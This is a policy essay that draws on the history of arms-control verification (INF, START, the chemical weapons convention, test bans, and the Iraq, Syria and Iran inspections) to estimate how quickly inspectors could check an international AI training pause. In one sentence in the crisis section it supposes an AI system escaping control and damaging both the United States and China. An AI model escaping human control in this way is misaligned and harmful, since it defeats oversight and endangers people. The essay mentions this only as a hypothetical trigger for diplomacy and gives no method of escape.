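Coe and Vaynman think disagreement over inspections contributed to the failure of the first round. Bohlen and colleagues give verification a smaller role and put more weight on Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West and on the arrival of the American missiles, which gave Moscow a reason to trade away its own. But they also think the treaty would have failed without verification. The Soviet side disclosed only in the last weeks that the banned SS-20 missile shared a nearly identical stage with the SS-25, a permitted missile from the same factory. The talks could have ended there if the two sides hadn't found a way to check the factory's output.

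A rushed negotiation did produce an intrusive verification system, but only after most of the politics had been settled. The Soviet Union had also become less attached to secrecy. Egel and Vaynman write that Soviet leaders had feared openness would expose military sites and make their own citizens doubt the Soviet system, but that they changed their view in the mid-1980s.

### An inspection agency in five months

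When the leaders signed the treaty, the United States had nobody to do the inspections. A task force had begun planning only about a week earlier. Its leader, General Eugene Daniel, later recalled in a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists that "there was no money, no people for a new agency, no structure". The Defense Department created the On-Site Inspection Agency on January 26, 1988, and the first 40 or so staff reported to a vacant office on February 8. Inspectors flew to the Soviet Union on July 1.

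The agency's first director, General Roland Lajoie, also described starting with a blank sheet of paper. This is misleading in one sense, because almost everything the agency needed already existed somewhere in the US government. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993) shows where it came from. The armed forces supplied Russian linguists, officers who had served as attachés in Moscow, and crews who had operated the American missiles that the treaty banned. Some of the treaty's negotiators joined the staff, and others taught the first training course. The Air Force flew the teams, the Defense Intelligence College organized the training, and another defense agency handled logistics. The planners had considered putting the inspectors in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but it had only 188 people, compared with 3.3 million in the Defense Department.

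This let Lajoie select 200 inspectors by mid-March. He had no time for thorough training or detailed guidance, so he personally chose the team leaders and relied on their judgment. Most had at least 15 years of military service.

The agency spent the remaining months settling details with the Soviets and practicing inspections. In three rounds of talks between March and May, American and Soviet officials resolved more than 100 questions the treaty had left open, such as how aircraft would refuel and whether an inspector could carry a flashlight. Starting on April 7, American teams played the role of Soviet inspectors and inspected all 31 of their own country's missile sites. Two senior officers had advised Lajoie to postpone these exercises because some team leaders weren't available, but he refused. He later called the exercises the most useful training the agency had done.

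Some of the open questions delayed the treaty. The US Senate put off its final debate until the two governments had signed a note in mid-May clarifying nine points of interpretation. It approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on May 27. If the negotiators had settled those points before the treaty was signed, the Senate might have voted a few weeks sooner.

The inspectors' first job was also fairly simple. They had 60 days to visit 133 facilities and check them against a list the Soviet Union had provided, according to Lajoie in *The INF Treaty*. They looked for missiles, which are large and easy to recognize, and measured and weighed them. By the end of the first year, the agency had carried out 245 missions, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.

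An AI inspectorate that only had to count chips could probably start almost as quickly, but one that had to judge what the chips were computing would have more trouble finding people. The government could reassign its own missile crews by order, whereas most people who understand frontier training runs work for the companies that the inspectors would be checking. After the INF Treaty, the U.S. Congress endorsed a database of people with the language and other skills to carry out future inspections. A similar list of AI engineers who had passed security checks and agreed in advance to serve would be cheap and might save months.

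### The instrument that wasn't ready

The treaty's hardest technical problem was at the missile factory in Votkinsk, about 600 miles east of Moscow. The factory could still assemble SS-25s, and a banned SS-20 might have left in a container disguised as an SS-25's. Thirty Americans lived at the site and watched the gates. They could measure every railcar carrying a missile and look inside a missile's canister eight times a year, but they had difficulty seeing past the third stage to the second, which was within six inches of the size of the SS-20's.

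The United States planned to solve this with CargoScan, a machine that could X-ray the missile through its railcar and canister. In January 1988 it was still in development. That April, American officials showed a Soviet delegation a full-scale model in New Mexico, and Soviet engineers later built the foundation, a rail line and a shielding wall. The final parts were installed in January 1990, 18 months after inspections began and two years after the treaty was signed.

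The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* attributes the delay to long negotiations over how to put the treaty into practice, as well as to technical problems. It describes CargoScan as the only part of the verification system behind schedule. Opponents of the treaty in Washington, including Senator Jesse Helms, used the delay as evidence that nobody could verify such agreements. Inspectors already had several other ways to watch the factory, so the delay probably did more political than practical harm.

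In an AI deal too, simple checks could start while engineers finished the difficult instruments, as long as the treaty didn't depend on those instruments from the start. The network taps and power meters for an AI pause are closer to difficult instruments like CargoScan than to simple ones like a tape measure. CargoScan also supports the case for developing tools jointly. If American and Soviet engineers had agreed on it before December 1987, it might have been ready when the inspectors arrived.

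The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as its terms required. The treaty itself ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of accusing Russia of violating it.

### Ready inspectors with nothing to inspect

START I reduced the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Its negotiators could use the INF Treaty as a model, and by the summer of 1988 they could watch its inspections at work. They still needed three and a half years after the INF Treaty was signed to finish START I. A working inspectorate may have helped, but it didn't make the remaining disagreements about strategic weapons easy to settle.

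The Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing START I in July 1991, leaving nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four agreed in 1992 to take on the Soviet obligations, but Russia would not let the treaty enter into force until the other three had joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons. Ukraine was the last to join, in December 1994, and inspections began the following March.

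The American inspectors did not cause this delay. According to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the On-Site Inspection Agency grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, partly because governments had concluded several other agreements that relied on inspections. For most of that time it was preparing for a treaty that wasn't yet in force.

New START came closest to having its verification ready in advance. The United States and Russia had 15 years of experience with START I inspections, and they negotiated the new treaty in about a year. But START I expired in December 2009, before they had finished, and the new treaty then needed approval from the US Senate and the Russian parliament. Inspections didn't resume until April 2011, so for 16 months neither country had the right to inspect the other, even though both had trained inspectors and tested procedures.

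The Americans also lost their permanent monitoring of the Votkinsk factory. START I had allowed it to continue, but their mandate ended when the treaty expired, and New START did not restore it. The Washington Times (2009) reported a dispute over who was to blame, in which Democrats said that an unpublished agreement between the Bush administration and Moscow had left President Obama's team no choice. Keeping verification capacity ready therefore requires a legal right to use it as well as staff and equipment.

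New START expired in February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

### A convention that gave itself time to prepare

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest of these cases to an agreement on AI in one respect. It had to cover private industry as well as military sites, because plants that make pesticides or medicines can also make ingredients for weapons. Inspections were a major difficulty in the talks, which took about 13 years. The Press' *Super-Power weapons verification begins* (1988) reported that the Soviet Union had refused to let British experts into two complexes at its Shikhany chemical warfare site, during a visit meant to speed up the negotiations. American missile inspectors began work in the Soviet Union that same week, so agreeing to missile inspections evidently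 hadn't settled the question of chemical ones.

The convention opened for signature in January 1993. It could enter into force no sooner than two years after that, and only 180 days after the 65th country had ratified it. The signatories used this time to set up a commission in The Hague, which wrote procedures and recruited and trained inspectors. The 65th ratification came in October 1996, so the convention entered into force in April 1997, and inspections began in June.

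Because the commission built the inspectorate during the wait, hardly any time was lost afterward. A two-year minimum wait would be much harder to accept in an AI deal made during a crisis, but governments could copy the commission by starting to hire and train inspectors as soon as they signed, or even during negotiations.

### How much of the waiting was avoidable

The four treaties other than the test limit took a combined nine and a half years or so between signature and first inspection. All but about eight months of that came before the treaties entered into force, when inspectors had no right to start work, so having inspectors ready sooner could have directly saved only those eight months. Better preparation might also have brought the INF Treaty into force a few weeks earlier and its X-ray machine into use 18 months earlier, but it could have done very little about delays caused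 by the collapse of the Soviet Union.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is harder to judge. If the two sides had already tested the cable method and agreed on rules for using it, they might have avoided most of the three years between the start of new talks and entry into force. They might have avoided a much longer delay if the early exchange of data had prevented the accusations of cheating. But support for the treaty was weak in Washington, which suggests opponents would have found other objections.

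These intervals probably understate the value of preparation because they start at signature. They leave out agreements that governments never signed. In 1963, for example, disagreement over inspections helped keep underground tests out of the test ban. They also leave out verification disputes during the talks, which better tools might have shortened, though in the INF case those disputes seem to have taken up only a small part of the six years.

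The months between signature and first inspection would also matter more for AI than they did for missiles. INF inspectors could still have found a missile built during the seven months before they arrived, but a company could finish a forbidden training run in that time and keep the result as a file that is easy to copy and hide. Governments could shorten the gap by letting inspectors in before ratification, under a temporary agreement. But the On-Site Inspection Agency needed five months even with Pentagon support and a finished treaty to work from, and the interim deal in the scramble plan would last only three.

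## Past agreements that could use inspectors and instruments already in place

In other cases, governments reached an agreement when the means of checking it already existed or were nearly finished. The first checks usually came within weeks, and sometimes checking began immediately because the instruments were already running.

### The 1963 test ban and its satellites

The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. After a dispute over inspections, it allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders, according to the National Archives. Rivals could also check that condition from outside the country.

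American, British and Soviet negotiators met on July 15, 1963, and agreed on a text within ten days, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Their governments signed the treaty on August 5, and it entered into force on October 10. Years of earlier talks had already narrowed their differences, so the ten days somewhat understate how long the agreement took.

The United States could already detect tests in the air, and its aircraft had collected fallout from the first Soviet test in 1949. A test in deep space would leave no fallout within reach, so American engineers developed the Vela satellites to detect its radiation. Technical advisers to the Geneva test ban talks had suggested the idea in 1958, according to *VELA*, a history of the program. Work began in 1959. Engineers flew trial detectors on other satellites in 1961 and 1962, and the Air Force ordered the spacecraft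 in November 1961, according to the U.S. Space Force. The first pair launched on October 16, 1963, six days after the test ban treaty took effect.

The satellites were less ready than those dates suggest. The first pair was launched mainly to find out whether satellites could detect nuclear explosions in space, according to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023). The pair launched in April 1967 was the first that could look toward Earth and detect explosions deep in the atmosphere. The Senate had still approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 three weeks before the first launch. A nearly finished instrument was evidently good enough, probably because a secret test in deep space would have been expensive and taught the Soviet Union little that it couldn't learn underground.

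The Vela satellites took five years to go from idea to first launch. If the United States had started only when the treaty was signed in 1963 and taken just as long, the first satellites would have launched in 1968. The wider Vela program also worked on detecting underground explosions, but these were still hard to identify when the treaty was signed, and the treaty did not ban them. The available detection tools may therefore have influenced what governments agreed to ban, as well as how soon they could check compliance.

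### Counting missile launchers from orbit

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) opened on November 17, 1969, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They produced two agreements, both signed on May 26, 1972. One limited missile defenses, and the other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Both took effect on October 3, but each side could start checking earlier because its satellites were already photographing the other.

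*Looking Closer and Looking Broader* (McDonald and Widlake, 2012) describes what the American satellites could do. The Corona satellites had flown since 1960. Gambit, which followed in 1963, could soon distinguish objects about two feet apart. Hexagon, launched in June 1971, could photograph in a single frame a strip as long as the distance from Washington to Cincinnati. When Hexagon found something new, its operators could point Gambit at it for a closer look.

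McDonald and Widlake think these pictures gave presidents the confidence to sign arms agreements. In a 1972 speech quoted by The Space Review, Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, also called photographic satellites the primary means of verifying SALT. All three worked for agencies that ran the satellites, so they had reason to praise them. But both agreements support the claim, because they relied on "national technical means", the diplomats' phrase for satellites that the United States would not yet admit to having, and did not provide for inspectors.

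Relying on satellites also limited what the two sides could restrict. Satellite images showed missile silos, but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I did not limit warheads, and both countries added thousands in the following years. Better instruments might not have led to a limit, because the United States was ahead in missiles with several warheads and had little desire to give them up.

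Having the satellites didn't persuade the Soviet Union to negotiate either. The United States proposed talks in December 1966, when Corona had been flying for six years, and Moscow equivocated until May 1968. *SALT Treaties* connects the change to the number of strategic weapons the Soviet Union had by then. This resembles the Chinese fear of a deal that locks in second place. A trailing power that expects to catch up has reason to wait, even if it can already check what its rival is doing.

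### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 banned underground tests as well. A disarmament conference in Geneva had created the Group of Scientific Experts 20 years earlier, in 1976, according to the group's report to the Committee on Disarmament. The experts worked out how countries could collect and share seismic data to check such a ban, and then tested the procedures. More than 50 countries took part over two decades, and every report and procedure needed unanimous agreement. That requirement slowed the work, but it made it harder for any government to claim later that a rival had designed the system.

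Talks on the treaty itself opened only in January 1994. The experts' third large trial began full operation on January 1, 1995, according to Ringdal (1996), so a working test network was running 20 months before the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty. The chair of the talks had wanted to finish by the spring of 1995. The nuclear powers thwarted that plan, and France and China had domestic reasons for delay, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). Both countries continued testing into 1996. More preparation by seismologists would not have overcome the nuclear powers' resistance.

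Daley cites the group as evidence that rivals can test verification together before they agree on a treaty. But AI is developing too fast for a 20-year program, so Daley suggests short testing cycles that could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

The treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Governments built the network anyway, and by June 2025 they had installed 301 of its 321 planned stations, according to the organization that runs it (CTBTO, 2025).

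The stations can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. They detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). There are also provisions for investigating smaller explosions, including on-site inspections, but nobody can use them until the treaty enters into force.

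Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the test-ban treaty and fewer than a dozen since (Floyd, 2026). Its monitoring network can't explain most of that fall, because the Soviet Union and the United States had both stopped testing by the end of 1992. The network also hasn't ended suspicion. In late 2025 Trump accused Russia and China of testing and said he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis", according to Newsday. If the alleged explosions were too small for the stations to detect, inspectors might be able to settle the question, but no agency has the right to send them.

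### Seventeen days in Syria

After a chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, on August 21, 2013, the United States threatened Syria with air strikes. On September 14, after three days of talks in Geneva, American and Russian negotiators agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

The convention's inspectorate, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), approved a detailed plan on September 27, and the UN Security Council endorsed it hours later. The United Nations' *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013) reports that a joint 35-person team reached Damascus on October 1, 17 days after the framework and four days after the approvals. It also reports that inspectors made their first verification visit on October 6, when Syrian workers began destroying warheads, bombs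 and mixing equipment with cutting torches and angle grinders.

The OPCW already had trained inspectors and 16 years of experience. It had also agreed with the United Nations in August 2011 on how to coordinate security for their staff. An agreement like that takes very few resources to prepare, but negotiating one during a civil war could easily have taken longer than the four days.

Syria agreed to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, so inspectors could start work before it took effect there, a month after Syria joined. This is a precedent for admitting inspectors under an AI agreement before it is ratified.

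Inspectors in Syria started quickly but did not find everything. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission ended on September 30, 2014, but the OPCW never accepted the Assad government's declaration as complete. Its investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons again in 2017 and 2018.

### Inspectors already in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, has had a safeguards agreement with Iran since 1974. Before the interim nuclear deal of 2013, it usually had one or two teams of two inspectors in the country, according to Trend.

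Iran and six world powers agreed on an interim deal on November 24, 2013, after about six weeks of formal talks that followed years of failed ones. Iran would limit its nuclear program for six months in return for some relief from sanctions. The deal took effect 57 days later, on January 20, 2014.

The inspectors caused little of that delay. The seven governments took 50 days to settle how to carry out the deal and ask the IAEA to monitor it, and it took effect a week later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2014) records that inspectors applied extra surveillance at the Natanz enrichment plants the day the deal took effect. Kimball's *IAEA Confirms Iran Is Complying with First Phase of Nuclear Deal* (2014) reports that they had also begun daily inspections at Natanz and at a second enrichment site, Fordow. The agency's board formally endorsed the monitoring four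 days after it started.

Even so, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told the board that the agency would need nearly twice as many staff for verification in Iran. His *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors* puts the extra cost at about six million euros for six months, of which only half a million could come from rearranging existing work. An AI inspectorate sized for ordinary times would probably face the same problem, and might find extra specialists harder to hire.

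The interim deal also lasted much longer than planned. The parties extended it in July 2014 and again that November, according to Iran Watch's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2015). They agreed on a full deal in July 2015, which took effect on January 16, 2016, almost two years after the interim one. This is mildly encouraging for the scramble plan's interim deal. But experienced inspectors and agreed ways of measuring uranium were available for the Iran deal from its first day. And the United States left the full deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying.

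### Two agencies in Iraq

Iraq in 1991 allows an unusually direct comparison between an existing inspectorate and a new one. The Security Council's April 3 resolution ordering Iraq to disarm gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles.

| Inspections | Agency | First inspection | Days after the resolution |
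|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | IAEA, already operating | May 14 | 41 |
| Chemical | UNSCOM, newly created | June 9 | 67 |
| Missiles | UNSCOM | June 30 | 88 |
| Biological | UNSCOM | By August 2 | 121 at most |

The IAEA had no team waiting either. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, describes starting on April 15 with an empty office and a planning staff of six. But the staff could draw on the agency's own inspectors, laboratories and radiation experts, and governments lent specialists in weapons and bomb disposal. A team of 35 left Vienna four weeks later. Thorne writes that the UN's chemical and missile teams took longer to train and organize because they had not worked together before.

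Thorne worked for the IAEA's team and may have judged it generously. The agencies' tasks also differed. Chemical inspectors, for example, had to prepare for leaking munitions, and Iraq was still revising its chemical and missile declarations in mid-May. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* shows that the agreement on the commission's rights in Iraq took effect only on May 14, the day the nuclear inspections began. UNSCOM's chemical teams started 26 days later and its missile teams 47 days later, which gives a rough estimate of the time an existing organization saved.

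An inspectorate can be ready to visit declared sites and still know very little about what is happening elsewhere. The IAEA inspected Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear center twice a year, but the facilities Iraq had declared there occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret program to enrich uranium.

One of the first clues came from Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers. Inspectors noticed that the site's electricity supply was far too large for that work. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first inspection team had left. The inspectors had initially looked for centrifuges, but the discs turned out to be magnets for an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned decades earlier.

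The second team tracked the equipment to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived at another camp without warning. While guards held the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Colleagues chased the convoy by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program on July 7. The IAEA's board found Iraq in violation of its safeguards agreement on July 18, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991).

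Inspectors needed 65 days from the first inspection to reach that finding, even with intelligence photographs, surprise visits and a defeated opponent. The biological program took far longer to uncover. Iraq told the first biological team in August 1991 that its research was defensive, and admitted to an offensive program only in July 1995, when faced with evidence UNSCOM had gathered. Inspectors for an AI agreement might reach a rival's data centers just as quickly, then spend months working out why one of them used so much electricity.

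### Comparing the fast cases with the slow ones

The table below lists these cases with the slower ones. For the emergencies, it gives the date of the framework, deal or resolution instead of the signature date.

| Agreement | Means of checking at signature | Start of talks to signature | Signature to entry into force | Signature to first check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Satellites in use | 2 years 6 months | 4 months | None |
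| Comprehensive Test Ban (1996) | Test network running | 2 years 8 months | Not in force after 30 years | None for the network, but no inspections yet |
| Limited Test Ban (1963) | Ready for the air, nearly ready for space | 3 weeks, after years of earlier talks | 2 months | None for the air, 10 weeks for space |
| Syria (2013) | Existing agency | 3 days | 1 month, but applied at once | 3 weeks |
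| Iraq, nuclear (1991) | Existing agency | Imposed | 3 days | 6 weeks |
| Iran, interim deal (2013) | Inspectors in the country | 6 weeks, after years of earlier talks | 8 weeks | None for routine visits, 8 weeks for the added checks |
| Iraq, chemical and missile (1991) | New agency | Imposed | 3 days | 10 and 13 weeks |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Agency created afterward | 6 years | 6 months | 7 months |
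| New START (2010) | Trained inspectors | About 1 year | 10 months | 1 year |
| START I (1991) | Inspectors from the INF Treaty | 9 years | 3 years 4 months | 3 years 7 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Agency built during the wait | About 13 years | 4 years 3 months | 4 years 5 months |
| Threshold Test Ban (1974) | Disputed | 5 weeks | 16 years 5 months | 14 years 1 month |

Cases with ready tools mostly appear near the top, but New START is an exception because its trained inspectors had to wait for ratification. In the fast cases, checking could begin without a parliament's approval. Satellites needed no permission, Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, and the Iran deal was a political commitment that needed no ratification. In Iraq, the Security Council ordered the inspections. The legal form of a deal may therefore have mattered at least as much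 as whether inspectors were ready.

The emergency cases are also weak evidence of how soon inspections could begin between equal powers. Iraq had just lost a war, Syria faced air strikes, and sanctions were damaging Iran's economy. None of them received a right to inspect the United States in return. The United States and China would each have to admit the other's inspectors, and neither could order the other to hurry. No pair of rival powers in the table had inspectors working on each other's territory less than seven months after signing. Powerful rivals that began checking sooner used instruments that worked from a distance.

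Another difficulty is that governments may sign only the deals they can already check. Suppose they considered ten limits and signed the three that satellites could monitor. All three would show short waits, even if preparation hadn't sped up any of them. The 1963 test ban and SALT I look somewhat like this, since the test ban left out most underground tests and SALT I left out warheads. A training cap would be harder to check, like the parts those agreements left out.

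The Iraqi comparison largely avoids both problems. The IAEA and UNSCOM worked in the same defeated country under the same resolution, so neither Iraq's weakness nor the choice of an easy deal can explain the difference between them. The gap of about four to seven weeks is still uncertain because their tasks differed. Comparing the On-Site Inspection Agency with the OPCW in Syria gives a higher estimate. The agency needed five months to begin work, while the OPCW made its first verification visit nine days after approving its plan. Using an existing organization probably saves one to five months, if it has a right to enter.

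That saving is small compared with the years several treaties took to enter into force, but it would matter a great deal to the scramble plan's three-month deal. UNSCOM's missile inspectors took 88 days to start, so a new AI inspectorate that took as long would begin work just as the deal ran out.

Starting early on instruments can save more time. The Vela satellites took five years from idea to launch, and that would have been true whether the Soviet Union was strong or weak. The United States built them because it was already negotiating a test ban, so their readiness partly reflects its interest in a deal. But if the engineering had started in August 1963, the United States could not have had a detector in orbit by October, however much it wanted a deal.

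## Whether ready verification shortens talks when a crisis opens a window

Inspectors can start work quickly only if the two governments have reached a deal. Ready-made verification might help them reach one sooner, because negotiators would have one less subject to settle and leaders would have something specific to offer. But good verification also helps a deal last, and rivals who expect a deal to bind them for years have more reason to bargain hard over its terms.

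The INF talks suggest where ready-made verification tools might save time. *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book about arms control, describes a meeting between Reagan and his advisers in a Miami hotel on September 10, 1987. The talks had stalled, and the advisers brought a list of unsettled issues, with how closely to verify the treaty at the top. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty three months later. If the two countries had already tested a verification system together, the advisers could have asked Reagan to approve it instead of asking what kind he wanted.

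A tested system would not have settled the advisers' other argument, about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The following February, during planning for another possible treaty, Secretary of State George Shultz said the United States would have to weigh how intrusive it wanted inspections to be against their effect on its own security. Joint tests can measure what an inspection exposes, but a president still has to decide how much exposure to accept.

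### Two quick deals after a shock

Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 and the September 11 attacks as signs that a severe threat can lead even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. They add that states might still do so only if they can verify each other's compliance. The first agreement after the missile crisis did not depend on such verification.

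On June 20, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet representatives signed an agreement to set up a hotline between their capitals. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". According to FAS, each government was responsible for the link on its own territory, and an annex covered the route, equipment and costs. The agreement needed no inspections, because each side could test the line by using it and neither had given up anything it could secretly take back.

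The idea was also older than the crisis. *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*, from the German political foundation KAS, notes that both countries' draft disarmament treaties of early 1962 already called for fast communication between heads of state. After the crisis, the two governments could agree on that item separately from a hopelessly ambitious treaty.

Verification mattered more to the limited test ban, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed that August. According to *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998), they had by then spent six years bargaining over a complete ban. The missile crisis did not resolve their dispute over inspections, so they settled for a smaller deal they could check from a distance. With a trusted way to identify underground tests, they might have reached a larger deal in the same few months.

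Governments moved even faster after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 26, 1986. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the agency's board decided on May 21 to have experts draft two conventions. One would require governments to report nuclear accidents that might affect other countries, and the other would help them send assistance. Experts from 62 countries met on July 21 and finished both texts by August 15. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, governments adopted the first convention on September 26, and it entered into force a month later.

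The notification convention does not provide for inspectors. The country where an accident happens must report it, and if it stayed silent, its neighbors might detect the radiation themselves. Poland's expert told the meeting that a contamination monitoring system his country had run since 1964 had worked well during the Chernobyl emergency.

The experts had the most trouble deciding whether the convention should cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Until the day before the meeting ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of them. He then accepted an article under which governments "may" report other kinds of accident, and the Soviet, Chinese and British experts also said their governments would do so voluntarily. Italy's expert welcomed that article but refused to join the consensus on the convention's scope, because governments would have to report only accidents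 they judged to have significant effects abroad. As with the test ban, the negotiators finished quickly by leaving out, or making optional, the part that would have burdened the nuclear powers most.

They also had an earlier text to work from, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which came out of work that the agency's board had authorized in 1982. Readiness therefore probably did help in 1986, although governments mostly had wording ready.

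The hotline and the notification convention are weak evidence of how quickly rivals could agree to a pause, because both mainly promised communication. The US-China incident channel of September 2026 is a similar agreement. A pause would require each government to stop an activity it could secretly resume, so verification would be much harder to leave out.

### What opens a window

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress on global AI governance may require a crisis. Their paper for Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the United States and China as currently unwilling to accept enforceable limits. A crisis could change that by making inaction too harmful, but only for a limited time, because attention shifts and the old interests regain influence. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, but they recommend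 preparing for one so that governments don't have to negotiate from scratch.

Three earlier crises led to different amounts of international cooperation. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2008, governments coordinated quickly, strengthened banking rules and created the Financial Stability Board. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, all the major economies were suffering, and experts broadly understood how the crisis had spread. WannaCry, a ransomware attack in 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but the attack led to little international governance because no institution had the authority or a prepared procedure. COVID-19 did far more damage than either, yet governments argued over its origin, competed for vaccines and built little that would help with the next global threat.

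These cases suggest that a severe crisis is not enough. An AI system that escaped control and damaged both countries might push Washington and Beijing toward a deal, but a cyberattack that each blamed on the other's model could easily make talks harder. The cases are also a weaker guide to verification than to institutions in general, because none of the three crises led rival powers to stop developing a technology that each thought might decide its future. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves say that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Tools that revealed less might therefore help more in a crisis than tools that were merely ready sooner.

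In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Chesterman and Hall call for governments to begin building an international AI agency now. Such an agency could be one of the existing institutions that Wilkinson and colleagues want available in a crisis, but its founders would have to agree on its powers without a crisis under way.

A window could also open without an AI accident. Vaynman argues that arms control becomes more likely when political upheaval in one country, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes its rival less sure what to expect. A rival that had relied on an informal understanding may hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring, while one that had expected cheating may risk a deal, but only with close monitoring.

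To illustrate the second path with invented numbers, suppose a government gains 10 from a deal if its rival complies and loses 20 if the rival cheats. Close monitoring costs 2 and cuts the loss from cheating to 5.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Value of a deal without monitoring | Value of a deal with close monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | −17 | −5.5 |
| 50 percent | −5 | 0.5 |
| 10 percent | 7 | 6.5 |

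A government that is 90 percent sure its rival will cheat refuses both the monitored and the unmonitored deal. If upheaval in the rival's capital lowers that estimate to 50 percent, the government will sign only the monitored deal, even though it still thinks the new leader is as likely to cheat as to comply.

Vaynman identifies about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and expects upheaval to make agreements more likely on average. The INF Treaty is one example. American officials were debating Gorbachev's intentions while his advisers were trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 midterm election. Vaynman concedes that there are few precise accounts of how Soviet leaders interpreted these events.

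If this theory is right, verification is most valuable when rivals who expected the worst become unsure, which is the kind of window that matters most to an AI deal. But the monitoring may not have to exist yet. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty while its inspection system was still a plan, because they believed they could build it in time. Far fewer people would believe that about a plan to check what 100,000 chips are computing.

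### Why a lasting deal can take longer to reach

Fearon gives the main reason to doubt that better verification always shortens talks. Many political scientists had expected rivals to cooperate more easily when they cared about the future, because each would have more to lose if cheating ended the cooperation. Fearon points out that two governments have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it. Caring about the future makes agreement harder, because each side then gains more from better terms.

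His model has two phases. In the first, two states want a deal, but each prefers a different version. Each chooses how long to hold out, and both are worse off the longer they go without a deal. The first to give in accepts the other's version. In the second phase, they carry out the deal. Either can cheat, and the other needs some time to detect this and respond. After that, cooperation ends for good.

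Suppose that *s* is the difference in value between the two versions, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the yearly costs to each side of having no deal, and *r* is the rate at which each discounts the future. Governments that doubt a deal will survive have a higher *r*, because its later benefits may never arrive. In the outcomes where neither side gives in at once, the average wait for a deal is

*s* ÷ [*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *s*)]

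The total value of a year of cooperation is set at 1. Fearon's example sets *s* at 1, both yearly costs at 5 and *r* at 10 percent. The average wait is then one year, and the two sides have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year. If *r* falls to 5 percent because they expect the deal to last, the average wait doubles to two years and the chance of agreeing within a year falls to 39 percent. If *r* stays at 10 percent and the yearly costs double, the average wait falls to six months.

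The time needed to detect cheating does not appear in this formula. It matters in the second phase, where a state that gets *z* a year from the deal will keep it only if

*r* × *L* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* − *z*)]

where *L* is the time needed to detect and answer cheating, *a* is what cheating pays per year in the meantime, and *c* is that state's yearly cost once cooperation ends. Faster detection therefore makes a deal easier to enforce without directly slowing the talks. But it can change what the two sides have to argue about.

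Better verification can lengthen talks between two rival states that prefer different versions of a deal. If they can't enforce either version, they have no reason to negotiate seriously. If they can enforce only one, the state that dislikes it may as well accept it immediately. If they can enforce both, each holds out for the version it prefers. Suppose inspectors could check a complete halt to AI training but not a cap on it. Washington and Beijing would not need to argue about how high to set a cap. Once better tools made many different caps enforceable, they could spend months arguing over which to adopt. They might still prefer to have those tools, because a cap would let useful work continue.

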